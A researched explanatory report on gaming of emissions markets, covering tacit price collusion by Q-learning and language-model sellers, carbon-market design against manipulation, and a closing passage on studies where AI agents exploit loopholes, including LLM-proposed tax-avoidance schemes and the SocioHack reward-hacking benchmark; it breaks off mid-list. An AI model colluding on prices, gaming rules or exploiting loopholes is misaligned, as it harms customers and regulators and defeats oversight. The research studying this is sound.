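$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new situation and $\alpha$ sets how fast the program learns. At first the program tries prices at random, then it increasingly chooses the one with the highest entry. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that two competing Q-learners settled on high prices and punished price cuts, though nobody had programmed them to.

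#### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same kind of market. Two copies set prices for 300 periods, using the market history and notes they wrote for themselves. Prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers tried, by an amount that depended on the wording. Each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and the agents wrote about avoiding price wars. The researchers took this as evidence that fear of retaliation kept prices up.

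*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a different experiment in which language models, acting as firms, chose how much of several goods to produce. They divided the markets among themselves without communicating directly.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. In the experiment, the competitive price for two sellers was $1.47 and the price that maximised their joint profit was $1.92. The sellers were copies of an open DeepSeek model, whose prompts stated how much to value future profits. Two sellers told to value future profits highly charged an average of $1.80 over ten runs, 22% above the competitive price. The premium fell to 10% when one seller was told to value only immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see the other's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost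 no difference.

More sellers also made high prices harder to sustain, but by less than the reported percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller competitive price. With more sellers, competition should push the price lower, and their own demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five:

| Sellers | Average price | Premium as reported | Premium over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
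|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Five sellers never settled on a stable price, but they still charged well above the competitive one.

Collusion looks less fragile in the results for a second model, GPT-5-mini. Two patient copies charged an average of $2.31, 57% above the competitive price, and the premium was still 36% when the copies differed in patience and 42% when they differed in data. But $2.31 is well above the $1.92 that would have maximized their combined profit. Two copies told to care only about immediate profit charged barely more than their costs, which is below the competitive price. Since it erred in both directions, the model may simply be bad at finding the best price. When the prompt told patient copies to avoid collusion, their prices also fell almost to cost. Each of these results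 comes from only five runs.

### Is anyone punishing price cuts?

High prices alone can't show whether sellers are colluding or making mistakes. To tell which, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's response with its behavior in the original. If both sellers charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 has matched the cut in full. Some reaction is normal, because a seller trying only to protect its current profit, and not to punish its rival, would still match 29–44% of a cut.

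Q-learners punished a price cut by responding with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the seller that had cut first lost money. Of nine language-model agents tested without special training, only GPT-5.2 reacted strongly enough to count as punishing. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level.

Several of the other models seemed to anchor on the numbers they were shown. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, as if changing the currency, most of the agents' prices moved relative to the competitive level, which wouldn't happen under a real strategy. They also found that one model's prices followed its rival's previous price even when it was told to care only about the current period. Such an agent has no reason to fear retaliation, so this finding weakens one of the main pieces of evidence in the GPT-4 study,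 although Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4 itself.

Training can accidentally teach a language model to make undercutting unprofitable for its rival. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep prices high. They trained other copies against a rival that often undercut them, and these learned to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each type with a copy of itself, both types could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The first type ignored price cuts, so a rival that undercut it would have gained. The second type matched them, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. No language model learned to punish a rival with a costly price war until the researchers forced price wars into its training.

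Keppo and colleagues point out that customers pay the same high price whatever causes it, but the cause affects how long the price lasts and what a regulator can do. A new competitor can freely undercut sellers who set high prices by mistake, but it will face a price war if the sellers punish price cuts.

### Simulated traders and the Wharton study

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies financial trading instead of shop prices. Several Q-learners have information about an asset's true value that the other traders lack. Large orders move the price and reveal this information, so the informed traders can earn more as a group if each trades less. In Tran and Yu's version of the model, two informed traders acting as a cartel would each place orders about a quarter smaller than if they competed, and together they would earn an eighth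 more.

Dou and colleagues found that the programs kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". They identify two causes. When there is little random trading, the programs learn to punish a rival that trades too aggressively. When there is more, profits stay high because of a learning error. A program loses money on a large order because of random trades, and it stops placing large orders before learning that they are usually profitable.

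Tran and Yu's test supports the second cause. Their Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, yet when one of them traded more, its rivals didn't react at all and it gained. With little random trading, rivals reacted somewhat, but not enough to make cheating unprofitable. These results cast some doubt on the first cause, at least in their version of the market.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and the study itself says there wasn't one. For the learning error, this seems a fair objection to the word "collusion". But the extra profits exist whatever the behavior is called, and a law that bans only agreements may not cover them.

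### Traders that miss the competitive price

Calling high prices collusion also assumes that non-colluding software would have reached the competitive price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested this with a double auction, the format most stock exchanges use, in which buyers and sellers post offers until two match. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only what a unit was worth to them, and a fully competitive market would have produced six trades at $2.00. In a 1962 experiment, human traders had come within three cents of that price by the third round.

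None of the three models tested fully reached that outcome. GPT-5.4 made only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round on average, because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent until time ran out. Its markets captured 36–67% of the possible gains from trade. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did best, capturing 91% of the possible gains in the final round, but its average price was still $2.13.

So a price above the competitive level is weak evidence of collusion between language models. But prices in Struski and colleagues' experiment weren't always too high, since GPT-5.4's average was below $2.00 in three of the five rounds. Each round also stopped after 300 turns. Longer rounds might have produced more trades, and newer models may trade better.

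### What a carbon market adds

None of these experiments on language models included permits, and a carbon market differs from them in ways that could help or hinder manipulation.

Demand for allowances is concentrated. In the early EU ETS, the largest 1% of firms produced 59% of emissions, while the smallest 80% produced about 3%. With few large buyers, each has more influence on the price. But they can't easily watch each other. The sellers in most of the pricing experiments saw exactly what their rivals charged, while at the time of Hintermann's study, the EU published firms' allowance transfers only after five years. If Keppo and colleagues' result for unequal data carries over to carbon markets, this lack of information should make tacit collusion harder. It wouldn't stop a company from manipulating the price alone, as in the RECLAIM hypothesis, because that requires no cooperation.

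The cap fixes the supply of allowances, so high prices don't attract new producers as they would for an ordinary product, and firms need the allowances by a yearly deadline. Suppose firms need 95 million allowances, only 100 million exist, and one trader with no emissions holds 10 million of them. The firms can get only 90 million elsewhere, so the trader can set the price of the last 5 million. In the EU, a firm that falls short must pay a penalty and still owes the missing allowances the next year, so it might pay the trader up to the penalty plus next year's price. Limits on how many allowances anyone can buy or hold are meant to prevent this.

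RECLAIM gave each firm one of two deadlines, six months apart, to spread out demand, but this didn't prevent the price spike of 2000. In the first period of the EU ETS, firms received each year's free allowances before they had to surrender allowances for the previous year, so in effect they could borrow from the next year until the period ended.

Saved permits also weaken a squeeze. If firms in the example had 20 million allowances left over from earlier years, they would not need to buy from the trader. Liski and Montero (2008) found that a large firm with a big stock of storable permits can still raise the price by selling them slowly, like the owner of a large oil field. This does not happen if the firm's initial stock is too small to cover its own needs. Hintermann's objection applies here too, since a power company that has to buy permits may still want them to be expensive.

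Saving allowances also makes manipulation cheaper and harder to detect. Since 2008, a company that buys too many allowances has been able to keep them for future use, so a large stockpile could be an attempt to raise the price or ordinary preparation for a tighter cap. Hintermann's test therefore doesn't work on the later years of the EU ETS.

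## Market designs that have resisted gaming

The US market for sulphur dioxide (SO2), the main cause of acid rain, has run since 1995 without a publicly known case of gaming on the scale seen in the cement or waste-gas schemes. A carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern states has had a similar record since 2009. In both, firms have little control over the figures that determine how much they owe.

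### A meter in every chimney

Congress created the SO2 programme in 1990 to cut power stations' emissions to roughly half their 1980 level. Each allowance covers one short ton (2,000 pounds) of SO2. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave most allowances away, based mainly on the fuel each plant had burned in 1985–1987. The EPA doesn't update the allocation, so a plant can't get more allowances by burning more coal.

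Coal-fired units must have instruments in the chimney that measure the concentration of SO2 and the flow of gas. Multiplying the two gives the emissions for each hour. Plants must also regularly check their monitors against a separate reference method. If a monitor reads too low, the plant must scale its figures up. It can't scale them down if the monitor reads too high, so it pays for more SO2 than it emits until it repairs the monitor.

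An operator could also switch the monitor off when emissions are high. To discourage this, the rules fill gaps with values that get worse for the plant as gaps become more common:

| Share of hours with valid data | Value used in short gaps | Value used in longer gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
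| 90–95% | Average of the hours before and after | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80–90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

A hypothetical coal station emits 2 tons an hour normally, 4 tons when its coal is bad, and 6 tons at worst. If the operator switched off the monitor for 438 bad hours (5% of the year), always briefly, the gaps would count as 2 tons an hour and hide 876 tons. That would be fraud, and at $150 an allowance it would save about $131,000. But if the operator switched off the monitor during bad hours for a quarter of the year, valid data would drop to 75% and each missing hour would count as 6 tons. The station would then need allowances for 4,380 tons more than it emitted.

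China's high default value for untested coal also made missing data expensive, but firms could avoid the default with a false laboratory report. Faking a year of hourly readings is much harder, because they have to be consistent with the plant's fuel use and output.

#### Penalties and public data

EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) explains that each facility must hold enough allowances to cover its emissions by a yearly deadline. For each uncovered ton, the facility pays $2,000, adjusted for inflation since 1990, and loses one allowance from the following year. Allowances cost roughly $100–200 for most of the program's first decade. Even in late 2005, when the price briefly reached about $1,600, the penalty was about $3,000.

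The EPA has both the emissions data and the allowance accounts, so it will always notice a reported shortfall. The penalty therefore only has to exceed the price of an allowance. But the automatic penalty applies to hidden emissions only once someone finds them, so the programme depends heavily on its monitors.

Plants send their emissions data to the EPA every quarter rather than hiring a verifier to approve their totals. The EPA's software checks the files, and inspectors visit some plants. Plants do hire the contractors who test their monitors, so some of the conflict of interest remains. The EPA also posts quarterly emissions data, so competitors, researchers and neighbours can look for odd patterns.

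#### The compliance record

The EPA found that all units held enough allowances to cover their emissions in each of the first five years. The agency's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that power plants emitted 852,000 tons of SO2 in 2022, 93% less than in 1995.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because complying was easy for much of this time. In 1995 the participating units emitted 5.3 million tons and had about 8.7 million allowances. Later rules, cheap gas and new pollution controls then pushed emissions far below the cap. At the 2024 auction, the EPA received bids of $0.02 an allowance. At that price, covering all of 2022's emissions would have cost about $17,000, so firms had little to gain by cheating. The mid-2000s are a much better test because allowances were expensive, and compliance stayed close to complete then too.

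The weakest part of the programme was voluntary. In the first phase, power companies could enrol units that the law didn't yet cover and receive allowances based on those units' past emissions. They enrolled 182 units in 1995. The economist Juan-Pablo Montero found that many of these units' emissions had already fallen below historical levels, so their owners received spare allowances for cuts they had made anyway. The same adverse selection occurred in California's forests, and it appeared here despite excellent monitoring once owners could choose whether to join.

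### When the monitors can't be trusted

Chimney monitors work less well where enforcement is weak. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond studied Chinese coal plants that had to meet tighter SO2 limits from July 2014. The plants' own monitors showed concentrations falling by about 14%. Satellite measurements showed a similar fall around plants with the milder new limits, but not around those with the strictest ones. The mismatch appeared where managers had the strongest reason to falsify data, but satellites also pick up SO2 from other sources nearby, so it doesn't prove that any particular plant did so.

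Tampering sometimes takes no technical skill. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the inlets of air-quality monitors with cotton gauze, and a court later jailed several of them. The monitors measured the city's air rather than emissions from a chimney, and the officials had to meet air-quality targets. A regulator with its own targets can have the same incentive to cheat as a firm.

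Monitoring that isn't continuous leaves another gap. Some American air-quality stations take a sample only one day in six, on a published schedule. Using satellite data, Eric Zou found that the air was slightly dirtier on days when the stations were off.

Still, a market can work in a place with a poor record of enforcement. Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande, Nicholas Ryan and Anant Sudarshan tested one in the Gujarati city of Surat. They randomly assigned about half of 317 factories to a market in permits to emit particulates, while the rest stayed under the usual rules. Both groups had continuous monitors, but the factories in the market emitted 20–30% less, and they held permits for 99% of their emissions. They had also paid a deposit from which the regulator could deduct fines without going to court. Monitoring may therefore change little unless penalties are easy to collect.

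### Auctions in the north-eastern states

Eleven states now jointly run the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations. RGGI sells nearly all its allowances instead of giving them away, so firms have no allocation formula to game. According to Potomac Economics' *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025), 94% of the allowances in circulation so far first entered the market at auction. By the end of 2025, the states had sold 1.51 billion allowances for $10.1 billion.

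RGGI's *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026) sets out the rules. Firms submit secret bids during a three-hour window. The auctioneer ranks them from highest to lowest and accepts bids until the allowances run out, and all the winners pay the same price. Suppose 100,000 allowances are for sale and firms bid what the allowances are worth to them:

| Bidder | Quantity | Bid | Running total |
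|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25,000 | $30 | 25,000 |
| B | 25,000 | $28 | 50,000 |
| C | 25,000 | $26 | 75,000 |
| D | 20,000 | $24 | 95,000 |
| E | 15,000 | $22 | 110,000 |
| F | 10,000 | $18 | 120,000 |

Bidder E gets the last 5,000 allowances and every winner pays $22. Bidder A gains nothing by bidding $25 instead of $30, because it pays $22 either way. If winners paid their own bids, A would try to guess the lowest bid that could still win.

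The EPA's original SO2 auctions had a worse flaw: they gave sellers a reason to ask for less than their allowances were worth. The auctions matched the seller who asked for the least with the buyer who offered the most, at the buyer's price. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott showed in laboratory experiments that this distorted prices and that a single price for all trades worked better. The flaw did little damage in practice because firms traded mostly outside the auctions.

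Even with a single price, a large buyer can gain by asking for fewer allowances than it wants, though the same strategy can lose money for a smaller one. If A asks for only 15,000 allowances, demand at $22 exactly matches supply, and RGGI's rules then set the price at the next bid, $18. A saves $4 on each of 15,000 allowances, or $60,000. But it gives up 10,000 allowances that were each worth $8 more to it than they cost, so it loses $20,000 overall. If A and B were one company, it could cut B's request by 10,000 instead. It would save $160,000 and give up $60,000, for a gain of $100,000.

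#### Limits on buying and holding

RGGI doesn't let a bidder, or a group of associated bidders, bid for more than 25% of the allowances on offer. Firms count as associated if, for example, one owns more than 20% of another's shares or they have any understanding about the auction, even an unwritten one. An adviser who works for two bidders must not pass information between them.

The limit helps stop a firm from buying up allowances to squeeze the others, but it doesn't stop a firm from bidding for too few. In the example, it could even lower the price, because A and B as one company could bid for only 25,000 allowances. Total bids would then be 95,000 for 100,000 allowances, and everyone would pay the reserve price, the lowest price at which the states will sell ($2.69 in 2026). If we ignore RGGI's other supply rules, one missing bid would lower the price by almost $20. In an auction with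 plenty of bidders, one missing bid would affect the price much less.

The purchase limit applies to one auction at a time, so a firm can build up a larger share over several auctions or by buying from other firms. California's carbon market therefore also has a holding limit, which caps how many allowances a firm can hold. With a yearly budget of 300 million allowances, the formula lets a firm hold about 9.4 million, plus some that it needs for its own emissions. But a strict holding limit also prevents firms from saving allowances, and saved allowances make a squeeze harder to carry out.

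#### What the monitor found

RGGI hires the consultancy Potomac Economics to watch its auctions and later trading for manipulation. The firm's *Market Monitor Report for Auction 72* (2026) found no material evidence of collusion or manipulation in the June 2026 auction. Fifty-five bidders asked for 2.4 times the 18.3 million allowances on offer, and the price was $35.00. The largest winner got about 10% of the allowances. By a standard index of concentration, the bids were about as dispersed as if there had been 19 bidders of equal size. A separate Massachusetts auction that month had only eleven bidders, according to the firm's *Auction 2026-3* (2026), so each had more influence.

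Potomac Economics also looks for manipulation that starts outside the auction. A firm that plans to buy 2 million allowances might first sell 500,000 futures, which are contracts to deliver allowances later, at $1 below their real value, losing $500,000. If other bidders treat the futures price as a guide and the auction price also falls by $1, the firm saves $2 million. The best defence is other traders buying the cheap futures.

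The monitor's findings for 2025 are harder to interpret. At the end of the year, the ten biggest investors held 23% of the 175 million allowances in circulation, or about 40 million, and almost all of these belonged to one firm. After subtracting what firms owed for their emissions, the surplus was only 48 million. Firms without power stations held 4 million, so the large holder presumably needed some of its allowances for its own emissions. Potomac Economics reviewed large holdings like this one and found "no evidence that hoarding was a significant concern".

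Prices then rose from $26.73 in the last auction of 2025 to $35.00 in June. In September they reached $37.65, and the auction raised over $1 billion for the first time, as Courtin, Goodman and Brindle reported in *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (2026). In May Argus quoted an analyst who thought buyers were preparing for Virginia's return to the market in July, and that sellers might be waiting for higher prices, which would push prices up further. Potomac Economics' *Secondary Market Report 2026 Q1* (2026) found no anti-competitive conduct, but it covers the months before the surge.

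A firm that holds a large stock of allowances just before a price rise could be trying to squeeze the market, or it could have forecast well. Outsiders can't tell which, because the monitor keeps firms' bids and positions anonymous. Anonymity makes collusion harder, but it also means the public has to take the monitor's findings on trust, which it doesn't have to do with the EPA's emissions data. The monitor is paid by the states rather than the bidders, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the states earn more when prices are high. There is no sign that this has influenced the monitor's findings, and RGGI (2026) itself said in May that a long period of high prices would not meet its objectives.

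#### Problems at the edges

RGGI covers only units of at least 25 megawatts, so a developer could stay outside it by building several units of 24 megawatts. New York has lowered the limit to 15 megawatts for some units that share a site, which closes part of this gap there.

Penalties don't always work either, because a penalty per ton does little against an owner that can't or won't pay. A firm that falls short has to surrender three allowances for each one it missed. At the end of 2025, one facility still owed 304,000 allowances for a period that had ended two years earlier. Those allowances would have cost about $8 million at the latest auction price, not counting the penalty.

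Power can also come from states without a carbon price. If allowance costs make a gas-fired station in the scheme uncompetitive and a coal station outside replaces it, emissions from that power nearly double, even though the power companies are only choosing the cheaper supply. In testimony to Maryland legislators, the energy consultancy TCR modelled the grid that connects Delaware, Maryland and New Jersey to states outside RGGI, and estimated that the three states' participation in RGGI raised emissions across that grid by 2.9 million tons in 2025. The estimate comes from one model of a single year, was prepared for a political debate, and can't account for how carbon prices change which power stations companies build. But it suggests that a market can be hard to game and still move pollution elsewhere.

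### Rules that absorb surplus permits

Selling allowances doesn't stop a government from issuing too many. RGGI's first caps were far above emissions, and by the end of 2013 firms had 140 million spare allowances. From 2010 to 2012 auctions kept clearing at the reserve price of just under $2. Without the reserve price, prices might have fallen almost to zero, as they did in the EU in 2007.

The states then reduced later sales to remove the surplus. They cut 8.2 million allowances a year for seven years and 13.7 million a year for six years:

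$$(8.2 \times 7) + (13.7 \times 6) \approx 140 \text{ million}$$

The RGGI states made a further cut in 2021–2025 to absorb a later surplus of about 95.5 million allowances. These cuts worked, but the states had to count the surplus and agree on each cut. RGGI also has two reserves that respond to the price automatically. If the price in a 2026 auction fell below $8.41, most of the states would withhold some allowances, though they have never had to do this. If it rose above $18.22, they would sell extra allowances.

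Neither reserve causes a sudden change in supply. When the price is too high, for example, the states release only enough extra allowances to bring it back to $18.22, so a bidder can't unlock millions of allowances by pushing the price up by a cent. But the reserve for high prices can run out. In 2026 the first auction used up the whole year's supply, leaving none to hold prices down in June. In September only 1.1 million extra allowances, from Virginia, were available. From 2027 the states will offer a larger reserve in two steps, at $19.50 and $29.25. They will also stop withholding allowances at low prices and set a higher minimum auction price instead.

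#### The EU's Market Stability Reserve

The EU's version, the Market Stability Reserve, responds to the number of spare allowances instead of the price. When it began in 2019, the EU cut the next year's auctions by 24% of all allowances in circulation if there were more than 833 million of them, and by nothing if there were fewer. This created a sharp threshold like the one for cement plants. The EU changed the formula in 2023:

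| Allowances in circulation | Cut in auctions, original rule | Cut in auctions, after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 830 million | 0 | 0 |
| 840 million | 202 million | 7 million |
| 1,000 million | 240 million | 167 million |
| 1,100 million | 264 million | 264 million |

Under the original rule, 10 million extra allowances could remove 202 million from auctions. The reform eliminated this jump, but when there are between 833 million and 1,096 million spare allowances, each additional one removes one allowance from auctions, compared with about a quarter of one under the old formula.

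Traders can exploit this by buying allowances and holding them. Suppose a trader buys 1 million, and other firms have to cut their emissions by a million tonnes as a result. The number of spare allowances rises by 1 million, so the EU auctions up to 1 million fewer. The trader can later sell at a higher price. In 2019 Reyer Gerlagh and Roweno Heijmans recommended a charitable version, in which people who care about the climate buy allowances, hold them while the reserve shrinks the supply, and use them later.

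A trader would have to spend a great deal to profit from hoarding on a large scale. At €65 each, 50 million allowances would cost €3.25 billion but make up only about 4% of the 1.15 billion in circulation at the end of 2024. No case seems to be publicly known, but hoarding is hard to tell from ordinary saving.

The rule can backfire even when nobody is manipulating the market. In later work with Knut Einar Rosendahl, Gerlagh and Heijmans showed that announcing the closure of coal plants ten years ahead can increase total emissions. Firms expect to need fewer allowances, so the price falls today and they emit more. Fewer spare allowances then build up, so the reserve removes fewer from auctions. A price floor doesn't have this problem, because it responds directly to the low price.

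### Limits on credits

Most cap-and-trade schemes limit how many carbon credits firms can use instead of allowances. California's limit was 4% of a firm's emissions in 2021–2025, so a firm that emitted 1 million tonnes could use 40,000 credits. If 29% of them were excess, as Badgley and colleagues estimated for the state's forest credits, the firm would emit 11,600 tonnes too many, or about 1.2% of its total. Without a limit, the firm could have used credits for all its emissions, and the excess could have reached 29% of the total.

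A limit on credit use contains the damage but doesn't improve the credits, and buyers still prefer the cheapest. Even a limit that looks strict can be generous. If the cap falls by 4% a year, credits worth 4% of emissions can replace a full year's cut. The EU allowed firms to use about 1.6 billion credits in 2008–2020, equal to roughly half the emission cuts it required over that period, which left plenty of room for the poor-quality credits from Russia and Ukraine.

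The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has almost entirely avoided gaming through offset projects, partly by luck. It has awarded allowances to only one such project, for fewer than 100,000 tons, and low prices probably discouraged others. It will not accept new offset projects from 2027.

Washington State has a better solution. It cancels one allowance for each credit that firms use. Suppose the cap is 100 million tonnes and firms use 5 million credits, of which only 2 million represent real cuts. In a normal scheme, capped firms can emit 105 million tonnes, and real cuts elsewhere make up for only 2 million of the extra 5 million. In Washington, they can emit only 100 million, however bad the credits are. California passed a law in 2025 to do the same. The drawback is that credits no longer relieve a shortage of allowances, which is one of the main reasons firms want them.

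### What the durable designs share

The schemes that have held up best have several features in common, and most of the failures in carbon markets lacked at least one of them:

| Feature | Where it exists | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A physically measured quantity | SO2 in the chimney | Surveys of stove use |
| No estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Allowances under a cap | Forest baselines |
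| No sharp thresholds | RGGI's price reserves | The 50% line for cement plants |
| A checker that the firm doesn't pay | RGGI's market monitor | Auditors in Gujarat before the experiment |
| A penalty above the gain | SO2 shortfalls | China's original maximum fine |

A market that can't have one of these features can often use a partial substitute. Output-based allocation increases a firm's allowances gradually with its output, instead of all at once at a threshold. Assigning auditors at random weakens their ties to the firms they audit, and independent baselines are estimated by someone other than the seller.

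Measurement helps only if firms lose money when the measured number goes up. HFC-23 factories also metered their waste gas, but they earned money for each tonne, whereas power stations pay for each ton of SO2.

RECLAIM, the Los Angeles smog market, had most of the features in the table. Large plants had continuous monitors, and nobody had to estimate what they would have emitted without the scheme. Yet two companies may have overpaid for permits to support higher electricity prices. The features in the table protect the emissions figures but do little to stop firms from manipulating permit prices. To prevent that, a market needs many buyers, a supply of saved permits and a single public price, and RECLAIM had none of these in 2000.

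Few cases of falsified emissions reports have come to light in the EU ETS, even though firms choose and pay their verifiers and many calculate their emissions from fuel data instead of measuring them. Good regulators and the threat of losing accreditation may be enough to prevent falsification, in which case an independent checker matters less than the Gujarat experiment suggests. Or there may be more false data than anyone has found.

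The same doubt applies to every scheme with a good record, because undetected gaming would make a weak design look sound. A low number of known cases is convincing only if someone has looked for them using data that firms can't influence. The SO2 programme passes this test fairly well. The amount of sulphate deposited by rain over the eastern United States fell by around 70% between about 1990 and 2020, and power stations can't tamper with rain hundreds of miles away as they can with emissions monitors. RGGI's auctions have no equivalent check, and the main evidence against manipulation is the judgement of a market monitor who can see bids and holdings that the public can't.

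## Experiments in which AI agents find and use loopholes

Researchers have put AI agents into simulated economies, marketplaces and regulatory systems, and many of the agents found loopholes that nobody had told them to look for. Early agents could choose only from a short list of actions, but language models can propose any plan they can put into words, which gives them far more ways to get around a rule.

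### Simulated workers who learned to pay less tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small simulated economy in which four or ten workers gather materials, trade them and build houses for money. Another program acts as the government, which sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the government both learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A worker's reward rises with after-tax income and falls with effort.

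Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes. In the first version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), the most skilled worker, for example, paid less tax this way than on the same income spread evenly. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first $100 a year and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns $100 in each of two years pays $80 in total, while one who earns $200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays $60. If the two rates were swapped, alternating would raise the tax from $40 to $60. The workers alternated under schedules with lower top rates, where it saved them money.

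The workers kept to the rules, and their gaming did limited harm. In one version with four workers, the learned tax rates still balanced equality and productivity 12% better than a standard formula from economics.

But the simulated workers had no way to hide income or register a company abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the results depend on people responding only in ways the model includes. A simulation like this can reveal gaming only if its designers have included the actions that gaming requires.

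### Simulated carbon markets

The carbon market simulation by Wang and colleagues has the same limitation. Its five firms can move around, produce, invest or trade allowances, but they can't file a false report or choose a baseline. The researchers compared a learning government with simpler ways of allocating allowances, including allocation based on past emissions. They didn't report testing whether firms learned to inflate their emissions to get a larger allocation later. Nobody else seems to have published a test of whether learning agents game a simulated carbon market.

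*InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) came closest, with a simulation of climate disclosure. Five companies can spend money on cutting emissions or on greenwashing, which raises their public environmental score without cutting emissions. Three investors see the scores, and some or all of them prefer high ones. In one version, a dollar of greenwashing raises the score twice as much as a dollar of real cuts, so a company that spends 0.3% of its capital on greenwashing outscores one that spends 0.5% on cuts.

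Companies that the researchers programmed to greenwash attracted climate-minded investors. But companies that learned their own strategies tried greenwashing and soon dropped it, even when it raised their scores 20 times as much per dollar as real cuts did. The researchers think this happened because the investors hadn't yet learned to use the scores, so greenwashing cost money and brought nothing in return, while real cuts at least reduced climate damage.

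Hou and colleagues conclude that greenwashing is less of a problem than they had expected. That conclusion seems too reassuring, since real companies face investors who already use such scores. But the result suggests that a learning agent can miss a profitable loophole if using it isn't profitable while the agent is still exploring.

### Searching tax law for loopholes

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) criticise models like the AI Economist for leaving out clever ways of avoiding tax. They translated parts of real company and tax law into computer rules by hand. A search program then built multinational companies step by step, adding subsidiaries and licensing or transferring a patent, and favoured steps that raised after-tax profit.

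The researchers compared companies that did the same business in the same four countries. If the laws had no loopholes, their profits should have been nearly equal, but some made far more than others. The most profitable group used two provisions of Dutch tax law 5 to 30 times as often as the rest. In a typical arrangement, a company based in Ireland but managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the group. Real multinationals used this scheme, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", to avoid billions in tax between roughly 2000 and 2020.

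The program searched only for profit, but the researchers had chosen the laws with this scheme in mind, which made the scheme much easier to find. Their method is also hard to extend to other laws because the language models they tried weren't good enough at translating legal text into code.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 real American tax-avoidance strategies, mostly from the tax agency's public list of abusive transactions. For each one, they gave a language model the text of the relevant laws, the client's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

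One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, and one loses $100 while the other gains $100. The fund sells the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss to deduct. Other investors then put in enough money to shrink the taxpayer's share to 10%, and the fund sells the winning bet. The taxpayer has to report only $10 of the gain, so their taxable income falls by $80 although the fund has lost nothing.

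Three newer models were poor at recognising strategies that would fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy clearly failed, but each model still considered between 12 and 20 of them legally defensible. An agent with this weakness could break the law while trying to stay within it. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

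### SocioHack: real rules with the repairs removed

The researchers in the tax study asked for ways to avoid tax, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether a model would find loopholes when told only to get a high score. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems ("environments"). For 32 of these, they recreated real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, but left out the fixes.

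The paper discusses real regulations by name in areas such as share trading by company insiders, bankruptcy, international tax, drug patents, airline tickets and the salary cap in American basketball. None of these is a carbon market.

A language model wrote another 20 environments, each with a planted loophole, and people checked them. The last 20 retell the same stories in invented worlds such as a magical academy, so that a model can't simply recall a real regulation. Liu and colleagues designed the planted loopholes around ten types, taken from earlier research on how institutions fail:

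| Loophole type | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Improve the number instead of the result | Schools push out weak students to raise their graduation rate |
| State transition | Create a problem in order to solve it | Hospitals discharge patients too early, then readmit them |
| Eligibility | Manipulate who qualifies | A start-up registers shell companies to collect a tax break several times |
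| Local reward loop | Do well on their own target while the whole system gets worse | Police pick easy cases to raise their clearance rate |
| Rule inconsistency | Choose the most convenient of several sets of rules | Banks move business to countries with lax regulation |
| Ambiguity | Exploit a vague term | Online sellers post empty parcels to get a tracking record |
| Temporal | Take the gain now and leave the cost for later | Firms cut research to improve quarterly earnings |
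| Boundary case | Aim for a threshold | Applicants adjust their figures to just meet a limit |
| Observation gap | Improve only what the supervisor sees | Firms perfect their paperwork and change nothing else |
| Collusion | Coordinate where the rules assume independence | Researchers agree to cite one another |

#### The training loop

The main experiments used Qwen3-30B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download. Each round of training had four steps:

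1. The model read the regulation and wrote six plans for getting a high score.
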